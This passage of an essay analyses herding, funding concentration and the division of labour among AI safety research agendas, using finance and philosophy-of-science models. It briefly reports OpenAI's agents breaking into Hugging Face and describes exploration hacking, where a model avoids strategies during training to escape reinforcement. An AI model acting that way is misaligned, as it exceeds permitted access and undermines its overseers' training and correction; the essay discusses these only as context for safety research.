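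Now the second manager has a reason to copy the first, despite having the opposite signal. If employers realise that second managers copy, they learn nothing from agreement and their estimate stays at 50%, which is still higher than the 33% an honest dissenter may get. The two managers also share the blame if the investment fails.

Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding of this kind required smart managers to have correlated signals. In a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) show that Scharfstein and Stein's model doesn't need this assumption to produce herding, except in degenerate cases. Good forecasters are right more often, so a manager wants to appear to have predicted the outcome that now looks most likely, and the first manager's choice has already influenced which outcome that is. This somewhat strengthens the reply, because concern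 for reputation could then lead safety researchers to herd even where premise 1 fails and they work from separate evidence.

If we replace "invest" with "stay in the agenda", the model can explain why researchers leave late and why they leave together. While respected groups stay, a researcher who privately thinks the agenda is failing does better to keep quiet, and once those groups leave, a researcher who privately thinks it still has promise looks foolish. Each departure also makes staying a little more embarrassing for everyone else, which is a version of premise 4 that doesn't depend on prices.

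But this pressure is weaker than a margin call. A margin call follows from a contract and a price, and no argument about the true value of the stock will stop it. A hiring committee meets a few times a year and may listen to reasons, and a researcher whom one employer turns down can try another. The pressure also varies from person to person. In the model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, decision-makers with a high reputation herd less, because they trust their own information more and a bad outcome hurts them less. Junior researchers would then be the most likely to follow a famous team out of an agenda, and established ones could more easily stay. A famous fund that has borrowed as much as everyone else has no such protection from margin calls.

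No study seems to have measured how strong this pressure is in AI safety. The interpretability teams' moves do not settle the question, because the reputation model predicts that a well-regarded team will leave early and explain why, and we would expect the same if reputation played no part. One commenter on Google DeepMind's announcement wrote that "most people pivot quietly". Quiet exits would make any herding harder to detect and probably slower to spread.

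### Why a mistaken exit may be hard to reverse

When prices rebounded in August 2007, every share that a fund had dumped belonged to somebody who gained from the rise. When researchers abandon an agenda, nobody buys it, and no rebound corrects the mistake if they were wrong to leave. The team breaks up, people stop maintaining its code and data, and what the team knew may not pass to anyone else.

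Interpretability researchers may already have made one such mistake. In the field's early years, they studied individual neurons. Then they found neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things, most famously one in an image model that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, superposition, was that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. If so, researchers would have to separate those concepts before they could study the network, and many turned to tools such as sparse autoencoders.

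In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had also found it convincing. When researchers first looked at the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, they could interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata blames flaws in the model's architecture and says weak tools made them look worse. Ordinary architectural improvements, with no change in the model's size or training data, make 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

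Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarizes related results from Goodfire on language models. In one, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's error by only 2.9%. testingthewaters considers the work well thought through, but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to those companies' unpublished architectures, and expects that at least some of it will.

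If Cammarata is right, much of a research field abandoned a good agenda together on bad evidence, then spent years on the alternative. Nobody was forced to sell anything. The error unfolded more slowly than a fire sale and lasted far longer, because there was no falling price to show that direct study of neurons had become undervalued. Someone had to go back and re-examine it, and the person who did had been involved the first time.

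Somebody did go back, which also shows that an exit need not be final. Skills often survive a change of agenda. Google DeepMind's team reports that its members' experience with the insides of models transferred well to their new problems, so they could presumably take it back. AI agents can now run many of the experiments, so restarting an old line of work takes less effort than starting it did.

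Other losses are harder to reverse. One commenter on Google DeepMind's announcement, referring to AI safety more widely, observed that older researchers who had given up on a fundamental science of intelligence at least knew what they had given up. The commenter feared that the next generation would abandon the goal without ever learning what progress towards it would feel like. Some research also depends on private access. Anybody can reopen the question of InceptionV1's neurons because the model is public, but only people inside a company can study the internals of its newest models before release or read the private records of their training. If the company closes the team that does this work, outsiders cannot replace it.

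## The funding of AI safety does rise and fall with markets

Research agendas have no market price, but much of the wealth that funds them does. Independent safety groups depend mostly on grants, and their biggest donors hold much of their wealth in shares of a few technology companies. When those shares fall, the donors are poorer the same day, regardless of how the research is going. This is the main exception to the claim that the field has no marked losses, and it is the case in which premises 3 and 4 of the crowding argument are most likely to be true.

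### A few funders, with similar wealth

A public tally of AI safety funders from mid-2026 gives these figures, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| All others | 29 | 50 |
| Total | 554 | 1,780 |

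Coefficient's share drops from 72% in 2025 to 56% in 2026. A common measure of concentration is the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated, calculated as 1 divided by the sum of the funders' squared shares. It rises from 1.8 to 2.6.

These figures are rough. Some funders on the list give money to others on it, so the tally counts some grants twice, and Longview's 2026 figure is just its first-half figure doubled. Coefficient's $1 billion is also hard to reconcile with other reporting. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient is on track to give $2 billion to all causes in 2026, about half of it to global health charities. If the other half went to AI safety, nothing would be left for farm animals or anything else Coefficient funds. If Coefficient gave AI safety $700 million instead, its share of the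 total would be 47%. Another rough public estimate puts Coefficient's giving at $1.2 billion out of $1.6 billion, or 75%.

Most of Coefficient's money comes from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit from it personally. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation's arrival makes the field less dependent on Coefficient but more dependent on the price of AI companies.

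### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, puts their holdings at about 240 million shares each, so the pledge covers about 1.34 billion shares. A month before the public sale, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the pledge at the latest private share price. Later share prices come from Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, and Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*.

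| 2026 | Share price | Value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| October, latest private price | about $59 | $79 billion |
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | $112 billion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $150 billion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $131 billion |
| 24 November, lowest price | $75.61 | $102 billion |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $110 billion |

If the share price falls by about $1.30, the pledge loses as much value as all the funders in the tally are projected to spend on AI safety in 2026.

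Safety groups cannot spend any of this yet, and most of it may go to other causes. Canelakes reports that Anthropic's regulatory filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and that the founders have not decided when, how much or to whom they will give. The founders must also wait up to 365 days before selling freely, though they may be able to sell some shares after about 180. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

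A separate company fund further strengthens the link to the share price. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in the share price above a baseline, reportedly the offer price. The fund is worth about $70 billion at $83 a share and would be worth about $148 billion at $124.50 with the extra shares. A 50% rise could therefore more than double the fund, while a 50% fall would halve it.

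The limits on selling force people to hold their shares, which is the opposite of a margin call. That rules out a fire sale by these donors for now, but also stops them from moving into safer investments. Some did not want to. According to *Most donors get risk wrong*, buyers in April 2026 could not get all the shares they wanted because Anthropic staff preferred to keep them. When the limits expire, many donors will be free to sell the same share at about the same time, which could be a literal crowded trade. Those who have not borrowed against their shares can at least wait for a better price.

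### From a share price to a research budget

Suppose 60% of the field's budget depends on AI shares, and the shares halve in value. If donors cut their giving in proportion, the budget falls by $0.6\times0.5$, or 30%.

Some groups would lose much more than that. Funders often promise money two or three years ahead. If they have already promised 40% of this year's budget and honor those promises, the whole cut lands on the other 60%, which falls by half. Like a hedge fund's debts, the promises are fixed, so they magnify the loss on everything else. That loss falls on the groups whose grants happen to be up for renewal, however good their work is.

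But a donor can also choose not to pass the loss on to its grantees. A foundation that gives away $100 million a year from assets of $1 billion pays out 10%. If its assets drop to $700 million, it can still give $100 million by paying out 14.3%. It can't do this forever, but nobody will stop it for a few years while it waits for prices to recover.

Funders don't always use this freedom. In 2022 Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value. That year Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, cut its planned support for GiveWell's recommended charities from $500 million to $350 million after its assets fell. Those charities work on global health and had nothing to do with Meta or AI.

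### The collapse of FTX

The most sudden loss of safety funding so far came when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its charitable arm had launched the Future Fund that February to support work on humanity's long-term future, including AI safety. The fund planned to give at least $100 million in 2022, and perhaps up to $1 billion. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million to 262 grants and investments. On 10 November its staff resigned, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

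Some grantees had made plans, and in some cases hired people, expecting money that never came. Others had received their money but did not know whether they could keep it, because the people who wind up a bankrupt company can demand recent payments back. The Alignment Research Center, a safety group, said it would return $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several projects in the effective altruism movement, later agreed to repay about $27 million.

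Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI, biosecurity and effective altruism while it worked out how much more selective it had to be with less money available. It also invited applications from Future Fund grantees who had lost their funding, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered them a faster grant process.

Much of this looks like a forced sale. Many groups lost money at once, for a reason unrelated to their research. Groups that had never taken money from FTX were hurt too, because they now had to compete with its former grantees for the remaining funding. This is an example of premise 4, although no market price was involved.

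But FTX's collapse did not turn into a fire sale. The remaining donors had no lenders demanding repayment, so they were free to rescue some of the grantees, and they did. The cause was also different. A jury convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud in 2023, and fraud can ruin a funder whether or not anyone else has made the same investments. The demands that grantees return their money also have no counterpart in a crowded trade, because a fund that sold its shares in July 2007 did not have to hand back the proceeds in August.

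FTX's collapse did lead to something close to a forced sale. FTX had bought a stake in Anthropic for $500 million, and the people winding up the company sold it in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors. The stake would have been worth tens of billions at Anthropic's flotation price.

### Would the money vanish when the field needs it most?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked two outside organisations to investigate, and one of them, Redwood Research, had received a grant of about $36.6 million from Coefficient the previous November. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". TNW warns that the next wave of such money will come from shares in the companies that the grantees examine, so if those shares fall, there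 will be less money for scrutiny just as the case for it gets stronger.

The opposing argument is called mission hedging. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2019) argues that a foundation may benefit from investing more in companies whose activities it opposes, because it will then have more money when those activities increase and it needs the money most. *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* (Hillebrandt, 2018) extends this to other causes, including AI, and gives the example of a climate charity that can invest $1 million in either a diversified portfolio or oil shares. In the example, mild and severe warming are equally likely. The last two rows show the years of healthy life that the charity's profits would pay for.

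| | Mild warming | Severe warming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy years per $1,000 spent | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| Profit, diversified | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Profit, oil shares | $10,000 | $60,000 | $35,000 |
| Healthy years, diversified | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |
| Healthy years, oil shares | 100 | 6,000 | 3,050 |

Oil shares earn less on average but do more good, because they pay off when money is most useful. If $W$ is the money available and $v$ is the good that each unit of it does, the expected good is

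$$E[Wv]=E[W]\,E[v]+\mathrm{Cov}(W,v)$$

For the oil shares, the first term is $35\times55=1{,}925$ and the covariance adds 1,125, for a total of 3,050. The diversified portfolio has no covariance term, so its total is $50\times55=2{,}750$. The result depends heavily on the made-up numbers. With these profits, oil shares do better than the diversified portfolio only if money does more than four times as much good under severe warming as under mild warming.

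The same reasoning applies to AI if its shares do best when the technology advances fastest, leaving the least time to make it safe. Donors would be richest when safety work was most urgent, and poorest when progress had stalled and there was more time. In other words, the covariance would be positive. TNW's worry is about cases in which it is negative. Which side is right depends on why the shares fall:

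| Cause of the crash | Value of safety money | Side it favours |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress stalls | Falls | Mission hedging |
| Regulation slows AI and makes it safer | Falls | Mission hedging |
| AI improves, but profits disappoint | Stays high or rises | TNW |
| A recession or a company scandal | Barely changes | TNW |
| An AI accident frightens investors | Rises | TNW |

A company scandal moved Nvidia's share price in November 2026. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, closed at $173.73 the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over an affair. Deutscher (2026), in *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*, reports that the shares fell as low as $125, a drop of 28%, and rose 30% on the day he returned. A donor with Nvidia shares who had to pay a grant that week would have had less to give, even though AI had not become less dangerous.

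Readers of Hillebrandt's essay suggested that a scandal over an accident might hurt AI companies' shares while also foreshadowing worse problems. Hillebrandt replied that deaths involving self-driving cars had not shaken investors' confidence in the technology, and advised spreading a hedge over many companies. That advice doesn't help donors whose wealth is mostly in Anthropic. If a rival overtook Anthropic, they would lose money while AI advanced as fast as ever. They might also want the money more then, since they would have less influence over the leading company.

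*Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress* (2022) examines how closely AI shares and AI progress move together. Across industries, the correlation between revenue and share returns averaged about 0.2. The correlation between progress on AI benchmarks and semiconductor shares was 0.17, little higher than the 0.15 for the American stock market as a whole. At a correlation of 0.2, one quantity accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. The essay includes a guess that even a carefully built hedge would probably not exceed a correlation of 0.5, which would account for 25% of the variation. It gives a 70% chance that safety donors should not add to their AI shares as a hedge.

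The data end in 2021, when AI was a much smaller part of the economy, and the essay calls the correlations unstable. Investors now follow AI news far more closely, so today's figure may well be higher, but it would have to be a lot higher before most swings in donors' wealth matched the need for safety work. TNW's side therefore has the better argument about an ordinary crash. Mission hedging is strongest in a boom driven by rapid progress, but even then donors have to sell their shares and get the money to researchers while it can still be used.

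Neither side addresses how AI wealth may affect a donor's judgement. A donor whose fortune grows with AI companies has a reason not to fund work that might slow those companies down, even if the whole fortune is meant for charity.

### The case for several large funders

Funding more research agendas, as recommended in premise 5, would not protect the field from a funding shock. If one donor pays for 70 agendas, a fall in that donor's wealth can reduce funding for all 70. More donors might help, and Jack Lewars, who advises people on large charitable gifts, argues that two Coefficient Givings would be better than one twice the size.

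Lewars judges whether funding is too concentrated by asking whether anyone could replace a grantee's main funder if that funder left. Many of Coefficient's grantees have no such replacement. One programme officer's uncertain judgement may then decide whether an organisation survives. Lewars has also sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. The field comes to share its main funder's blind spots, and a scandal or bad investment at that funder affects the whole field too. It is also hard for one organisation to handle both $100,000 grants to new projects and $100 million grants to established ones.

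Funders can also grow only so fast. Coefficient and GiveWell together gave about $1.4 billion in 2025, and Lewars doubts that a large grantmaker can do much more than double its giving in a year, which would take the pair to about $2.8 billion. By one widely shared estimate, AI wealth could add $37 billion a year to American philanthropy. If donors sent most of that to two organisations, the money could sit unspent for years.

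Lewars accepts that new funders would poach experienced staff from existing ones and make worse grants at first. They might also hire people with the same views, or pay for the same project twice without realising it. Lewars thinks a sturdier field would be worth these drawbacks, and suggests enlarging medium-sized funders to avoid starting from nothing. Lewars runs an advisory firm and a small grantmaking fund, which both stand to gain from this advice, and tells readers to discount it accordingly.

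The most serious objection is the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each act alone, the most optimistic of them decides whether something happens. Suppose a project would do harm, and each funder has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a good one. With five funders who judge independently, the chance that at least one funds it is $1-0.95^5$, or 23%, and with fifteen it is 54%. This risk matters in AI safety because a well-meant project might speed up dangerous technology.

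Having more funders also helps good projects. If each funder has a 40% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, five independent funders will all reject it only about 1% of the time. Whether more funders are better therefore depends on how much harm the bad projects do compared with the good the others do.

Lewars answers that the curse is an argument for having a few professional funders rather than hundreds of amateur ones. A single funder can also back a harmful project, and it has no peers to talk it out of the mistake. Funders who consult one another are much less exposed to the curse, but their judgements become less independent, so a good project that one funder has rejected is more likely to be rejected by the next. It may be best for funders to consult one another about possible harm and otherwise decide alone.

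Having several funders would not be enough if they all held the same shares. Lewars imagines a foundation for each of Anthropic's co-founders, which would give grantees seven places to apply, but a fall in Anthropic's share price would hit all seven at once. The funders would also need to sell some of their shares. In the earlier example, if donors cut the part of the budget that depends on AI shares from 60% to 30%, and those shares then lost half their value, the field would lose 15% of its budget instead of 30%.

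## Why spreading effort pays in research when reducing variance is not the goal

Premise 5 of the crowding argument is that funders should support research agendas that look less promising than the favourite. People who agree often justify this by comparing research to an investment portfolio. The policy may still be right, but that comparison is a bad reason for it.

### The objection about variance

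Investors diversify to make their returns less variable. Suppose two shares move independently, and each has an expected return of 6% a year with a standard deviation of 20%. An investor who puts half the money in each still expects 6%, but the standard deviation falls to about 14%. Many investors would accept a slightly lower expected return for that reduction, because a bad year hurts them more than a good year helps.

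One essay that treats AI safety as a complex system applies this lesson to research. It says that a single researcher may do best to bet on the most promising approach, but that a field that does the same will fail if that approach fails. The essay's example is reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards by trial and error. The safety community spent much of its early effort on it and neglected the rest of deep learning, which later looked at least as promising.

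A commenter who works on interpretability called the comparison with finance mistaken, because safety work should make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible, not reduce variance. The best allocation of people depends on how much one more person adds to each agenda and on what each person is comparatively good at. The commenter thought the field might still be too small for diminishing returns to have set in. If a safety technique is useful only once it is fully mature, it could even be right to put everyone on the path most likely to succeed.

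The commenter is right about variance, but also agrees, with some hesitation, that a varied portfolio is probably worthwhile, because work on a neglected agenda can show whether more people should work on it.

Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argues that because nobody knows what future AI systems will look like, teams that start from different assumptions make it more likely that at least one of them is right. Krakovna valued the controversial theoretical work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for example, because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. This argument is about the probability of success, not variance, so the commenter's objection doesn't apply. But it doesn't account for the possibly more promising work that MIRI's researchers could be doing instead.

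### A calculation with two agendas

Suppose 100 researchers can work on agenda A or agenda B, and success in either is enough to prevent a catastrophe. With $n$ researchers, an agenda succeeds with probability

$$p(n)=c\left(1-e^{-n/k}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the agenda's ceiling, its chance of success with unlimited staff, which is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B. The number $k$ sets how quickly returns diminish. The first $k$ researchers bring an agenda to 63% of its ceiling, and the next $k$ close 63% of the remaining gap. If the two agendas succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-p_A)(1-p_B)$.

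| Researchers in A / B | Chance of success, $k=50$ | Chance of success, $k=200$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 34.6% | 15.7% |
| 70 / 30 | 36.4% | 14.3% |
| 50 / 50 | 34.7% | 12.9% |
| 0 / 100 | 17.3% | 7.9% |

The 70/30 split helps when $k$ is 50 and hurts when $k$ is 200. Suppose 99 researchers are already in A and one has yet to choose. If $k$ is 50, there is little left to do in A, and the last researcher would add 0.11 percentage points there but 0.26 as the first member of B. If $k$ is 200, there is still plenty to do in A, and the last researcher would add 0.12 points there but 0.08 in B.

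The gain from spreading effort here does not come from reducing variance. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the 70/30 split at $k=50$ raises the variance of the outcome from 0.226 to 0.232, so a field that wanted to minimise variance would reject the better plan.

The best division has a simple form. A should have more researchers than B by

$$n_A-n_B=k\,\ln\frac{c_A/(1-c_A)}{c_B/(1-c_B)}$$

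or about $0.98k$ with these ceilings. If $k$ is 50, the first 49 researchers should all join A and the rest should divide equally between the two, which gives about 75 in A, 25 in B and a 36.5% chance of success. If $k$ is 200, the first 196 should join A, so a field of 100 has nobody to spare for B. A field of 600 would have, and should put about 400 people in A and 200 in B.

So the case for spreading effort gets stronger as a field grows, or if AI agents let each researcher do the work of several, since that has the same effect as hiring. But nobody seems to have measured $k$ for a real agenda. Google DeepMind's advice to look for less explored settings, where more easy discoveries remain, suggests that returns diminish but doesn't show how fast.

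The commenter's other two considerations can favour spreading even when returns diminish slowly. One is comparative advantage. Suppose $k$ is 200, but 30 of the 100 researchers would be only half as productive in A as in B. Putting everyone in A now gives 13.8%, while leaving those 30 in B gives 14.3%.

Spreading effort can help the field learn which agendas to pursue. Suppose B's ceiling of 0.2 is an average of two possibilities, a one-in-three chance of 0.6 and a two-in-three chance of zero, and that a trial using a tenth of the field's effort could settle which is true. If the ceiling is 0.6, all the remaining effort should go to B, and otherwise to A. The overall chance of success is then 16.9%, compared with 15.7% for ignoring B, even if the trial itself produces nothing useful. Real trials are less conclusive, so this is the most that such a trial could be worth. This supports small,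 early tests of many agendas, but not keeping all of them going indefinitely.

### Agendas that fail together

The calculation assumed that the two agendas succeed or fail independently. The next table uses the same numbers and changes only how their successes are related.

| Relation between A and B | 70/30 split, $k=50$ | 70/30 split, $k=200$ |
|---|---|---|
| They never both succeed | 39.2% | 14.6% |
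| They are independent | 36.4% | 14.3% |
| B succeeds only when A does | 30.1% | 11.8% |
| *Everyone in A, for comparison* | *34.6%* | *15.7%* |

If B succeeds only when A does, B's successes are all redundant, so the 30 people in B contribute nothing. The field would do better to move them to A, no matter how quickly returns there diminish.

That version is rather strict, because B's team might find a solution that A's team misses even if A and B depend on the same assumption about future AI. Suppose A can work in 40% of cases and B in half of those, and that within those cases the two teams' searches are independent. The split then gives 32.4% when $k$ is 50. Putting everyone in A is still better for every value of $k$.

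A field can therefore have many agendas and gain little from the variety. Krakovna lists assumptions that different agendas make, such as that future AI will use algorithms similar to today's, that people can directly specify what they want from an AI system, or that an AI system will consist of separate modules. Two agendas that share all their doubtful assumptions will tend to succeed or fail together, however different their methods look, so the field gains little by dividing people between them. Dividing people helps most when two agendas never both succeed, and agendas that start from opposite assumptions may be close to that case.

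The calculation also assumes that one success is enough. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda supports a portfolio for a different reason. He thinks several techniques may each add some confidence that a system is safe, even if none would be enough alone.

### Why a community should back the less likely theory

Philosophers of science debated this decades earlier. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asks readers to imagine the chemists of 1787 choosing between the phlogiston theory of combustion and Lavoisier's new chemistry. Just before noon on 23 April, the evidence favours phlogiston by 51 to 49. At noon Lavoisier completes an experiment that reverses the figures. If every chemist follows the evidence, the whole profession switches theories as soon as the news spreads.

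This is a very pure case of correlated switching. Each chemist is being reasonable, but a ruler who wanted to discover the truth would never divide the chemists that way when the evidence was so evenly balanced. Kitcher thinks a community can need a minority even when everyone agrees, correctly, that the minority's theory is less likely. In the 1920s and 1930s, physical arguments seemed to rule out continental drift, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on it. Geology benefited from du Toit's persistence, even if it was irrational.

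Kitcher argues that a scientist who believes the likelier of two theories has reason to work on the other only if they care what the whole community eventually learns and take account of what colleagues are doing. He thinks a scientist who simply wants to hold true beliefs has no reason to do this, because work on a theory that is probably false will probably produce more falsehoods.

Kitcher uses the formula for $p(n)$ above to model chemists who have two methods of finding a molecule's structure. He assumes that the methods can't both succeed, as in the top row of the second table. A should then have $k\ln(c_A/c_B)$ more researchers than B, or 35 more when $k$ is 50, so the community should divide sooner than if the methods were independent.

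Kitcher then imagines chemists who care only about winning a prize. If a method works, everyone using it has an equal chance of being the winner, so a crowded method is less attractive. With all 100 chemists in A and $k$ at 50, each has a 0.35% chance of the prize. The first to move to B would have a 0.40% chance. Chemists keep moving until nobody can gain by it, with these results:

| $k$ | Everyone in A | Prize-seekers | Best division |
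|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.0% | 59.1% (68 in A, 32 in B) | 59.6% (53 in A, 47 in B) |
| 50 | 34.6% | 36.8% (91 in A, 9 in B) | 39.2% (67 in A, 33 in B) |
| 200 | 15.7% | 15.7% (all in A) | 15.7% (all in A) |

Selfish chemists do at least as well as high-minded ones who all choose the better method. They divide themselves almost optimally when returns diminish quickly, but at $k=50$ far too few of them choose B.

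Kitcher also considers methods that make little progress until they have a critical mass of workers. With such methods, a group that switches together can do something useful that its members could not do one at a time. Suppose each method reaches its ceiling at 40 people, with slow progress at first. If everyone works on A, each chemist has a 0.4% chance of the prize. A chemist who moved to B alone would have about a 0.04% chance, so nobody switches, even though the community has more than enough people to staff both methods fully. But if the head of a 20-person laboratory moves the whole group to B, each member's chance rises to 0.5%, and the community's chance of success rises from 40% to 50%.

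Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, applies this reasoning to the rule that whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit, while rivals who were close behind get little or nothing. He argues that the rule is especially good at distributing researchers among programmes in the way that benefits society most. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that this defence assumes that published findings hold up when others repeat the work. The rule itself discourages people from checking, since there is little credit for being second. This is a serious problem for safety research, because a false finding that a technique works could be worse than no finding.

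### What the simulations add

In Kitcher's model, scientists know each method's prospects and how many people are using it. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models scientists who have to find this out. They move around a simulated grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square is a way of studying some topic, and its height is the importance of what a scientist would learn there. The grid is flat except for two hills. "Followers" prefer squares that others have already visited, and "mavericks" avoid them.

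Even populations of 200 followers found both peaks in only 12% of runs. Mavericks did far better, and when Weisberg and Muldoon added some to a population of followers, the followers seemed to improve too. This looked like strong evidence that science benefits from a mixture of temperaments.

Most of the effect came from programming errors. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, examined the code and found "greater than or equal to" where the follower rule required "greater than". A follower on the plain would take one step, find its previous square just as good, step back, and repeat forever. The scientists who worked alone, Weisberg and Muldoon's baseline, had a different fault and stood still on the plain 98% of the time.

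With the follower rule corrected, 100 followers explored 23% of the hills in 1,000 steps. When Alexander and colleagues added 50 mavericks, the followers' share fell slightly, to 21%. The mavericks explored a lot themselves, but they didn't help the followers explore more. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) still cites the original paper, alongside Kitcher, to argue for more diverse AI research.

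This failure weakens premise 5 less than one might expect. Alexander and colleagues distinguish between people working on different projects and people having different ways of choosing projects. The simulations were meant to show the value of having different ways of choosing, but premise 5 requires only that people work on different projects. Kitcher's prize-seekers do this even though they all reason in the same way.

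### Do these incentives exist in AI safety?

Safety researchers mostly share a goal, which should make the problem easier. Kitcher calls scientists altruistically rational if they are willing to work on a theory they think inferior because the community needs somebody to do it. If everyone in the two-agenda example asked where they would add most, they would reach the best division without any prize. The danger is that they may instead ask which agenda is most likely to work, in which case all 100 would choose A when $k$ is 50.

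The commenter's mention of marginal returns shows that some people in the field do ask the better question. To answer it, they need to know each agenda's headcount and prospects, but the field has only rough counts and little agreement about prospects. Researchers can also overcorrect. If all 100 hear that B is neglected and move there at once, the chance of success falls to 17.3%.

The pursuit of credit does less to spread researchers out in AI safety than in Kitcher's chemistry example. Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer, so the prize goes to researchers whose method worked. Nobody can yet tell which safety agenda will prevent a catastrophe, so researchers have to get credit for something visible now, such as a striking paper or a better test score. That may still draw people away from a crowded topic where new results are hard to get. But it won't draw them to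 an agenda whose results would take ten years to appear, and concern for reputation can push them back towards whatever respected groups are doing.

Hiring, as well as personal ambition, can affect how much risk researchers take. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, simulates 100 laboratories, some cautious and some risky. The cautious ones succeed 80% of the time and earn one unit of credit for each success. The risky ones succeed less often but earn between 2 and 20 units. When old laboratories close, former students of the most successful laboratories open new ones. If students inherit their supervisor's success rate, a few highly successful risky laboratories can shape the whole field. If success at risky work can't be taught, which O'Connor thinks is often the case, selection tends to favour the cautious laboratories. Safety fellowships that place newcomers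 with established mentors could also favour cautious work, even if every mentor wanted more variety.

AI advisers may push researchers further toward similar approaches. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates researchers who make many linked choices about how to study a problem and can ask an AI system about some of them. When the system recommended the same best practice to everyone, its advice helped only if the choices it covered could be separated from the rest and researchers used it in moderation. Otherwise the community settled too early on similar approaches and did worse in the long run. Advice that took account of each researcher's other choices helped in a much wider range of cases. Safety researchers who ask the same few models what to work on could have the same problem, though the simulation did not model them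 specifically.

A large funder can divide researchers among agendas more directly than prizes do. Kitcher's ruler, who assigns scientists to theories, is imaginary, but one organisation supplies about half of the grant money in AI safety and could come fairly close to that role. Krakovna asked grantmakers to aim for a wider range of approaches, and mentioned the idea of filtering proposals for quality and then choosing among those that pass by lottery. A lottery suits a field whose experts can't agree on a ranking. But a lottery alone would not spread researchers across agendas, because if 90% of the good proposals were for agenda A, about 90% of the grants would be too. The funder would first have to decide how much to set aside for agenda B, which requires at least a rough estimate of $k$.

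## Agendas that need or back up one another

An investor who joins a crowded trade lowers the return of everyone already in it, but a research group that takes up a safety agenda may lower or raise the value of other groups' work. Premise 4 of the crowding argument, that each group's move worsens the position of the rest, therefore depends on how the agendas affect one another.

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a human judges who won. Training rewards the winner, in the hope that honesty is the best way to win. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) mentions two alternatives. In amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for AI systems to do. In recursive reward modelling, AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems.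 A company that got debate to work would have less use for either, so the three agendas are substitutes, meaning that success in one lowers the value of the others.

Debate also depends on other research. A model might avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them, a problem known as exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that ruling this out will take new methods for looking inside models. Debate and this kind of interpretability are complements, because both are necessary parts of one solution and success in one raises the value of the other.

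A company could also back up debate with separate tests of the model's behaviour, in case the training had failed without anyone noticing. Debate and the tests would then be redundant layers of protection. A company would still use both, even though layers are, strictly speaking, substitutes, because a better first layer leaves less for the second to catch.

### When every part is necessary

Suppose a solution needs two parts, and each succeeds with probability $n/100$ when $n$ of 100 researchers work on it. If the parts succeed independently, a 50/50 split gives a 25% chance of success, a 90/10 split gives 9%, and a 100/0 split gives 0%. Putting everyone on the favourite is sometimes the best plan when either agenda is enough, but it is the worst plan when both are needed.

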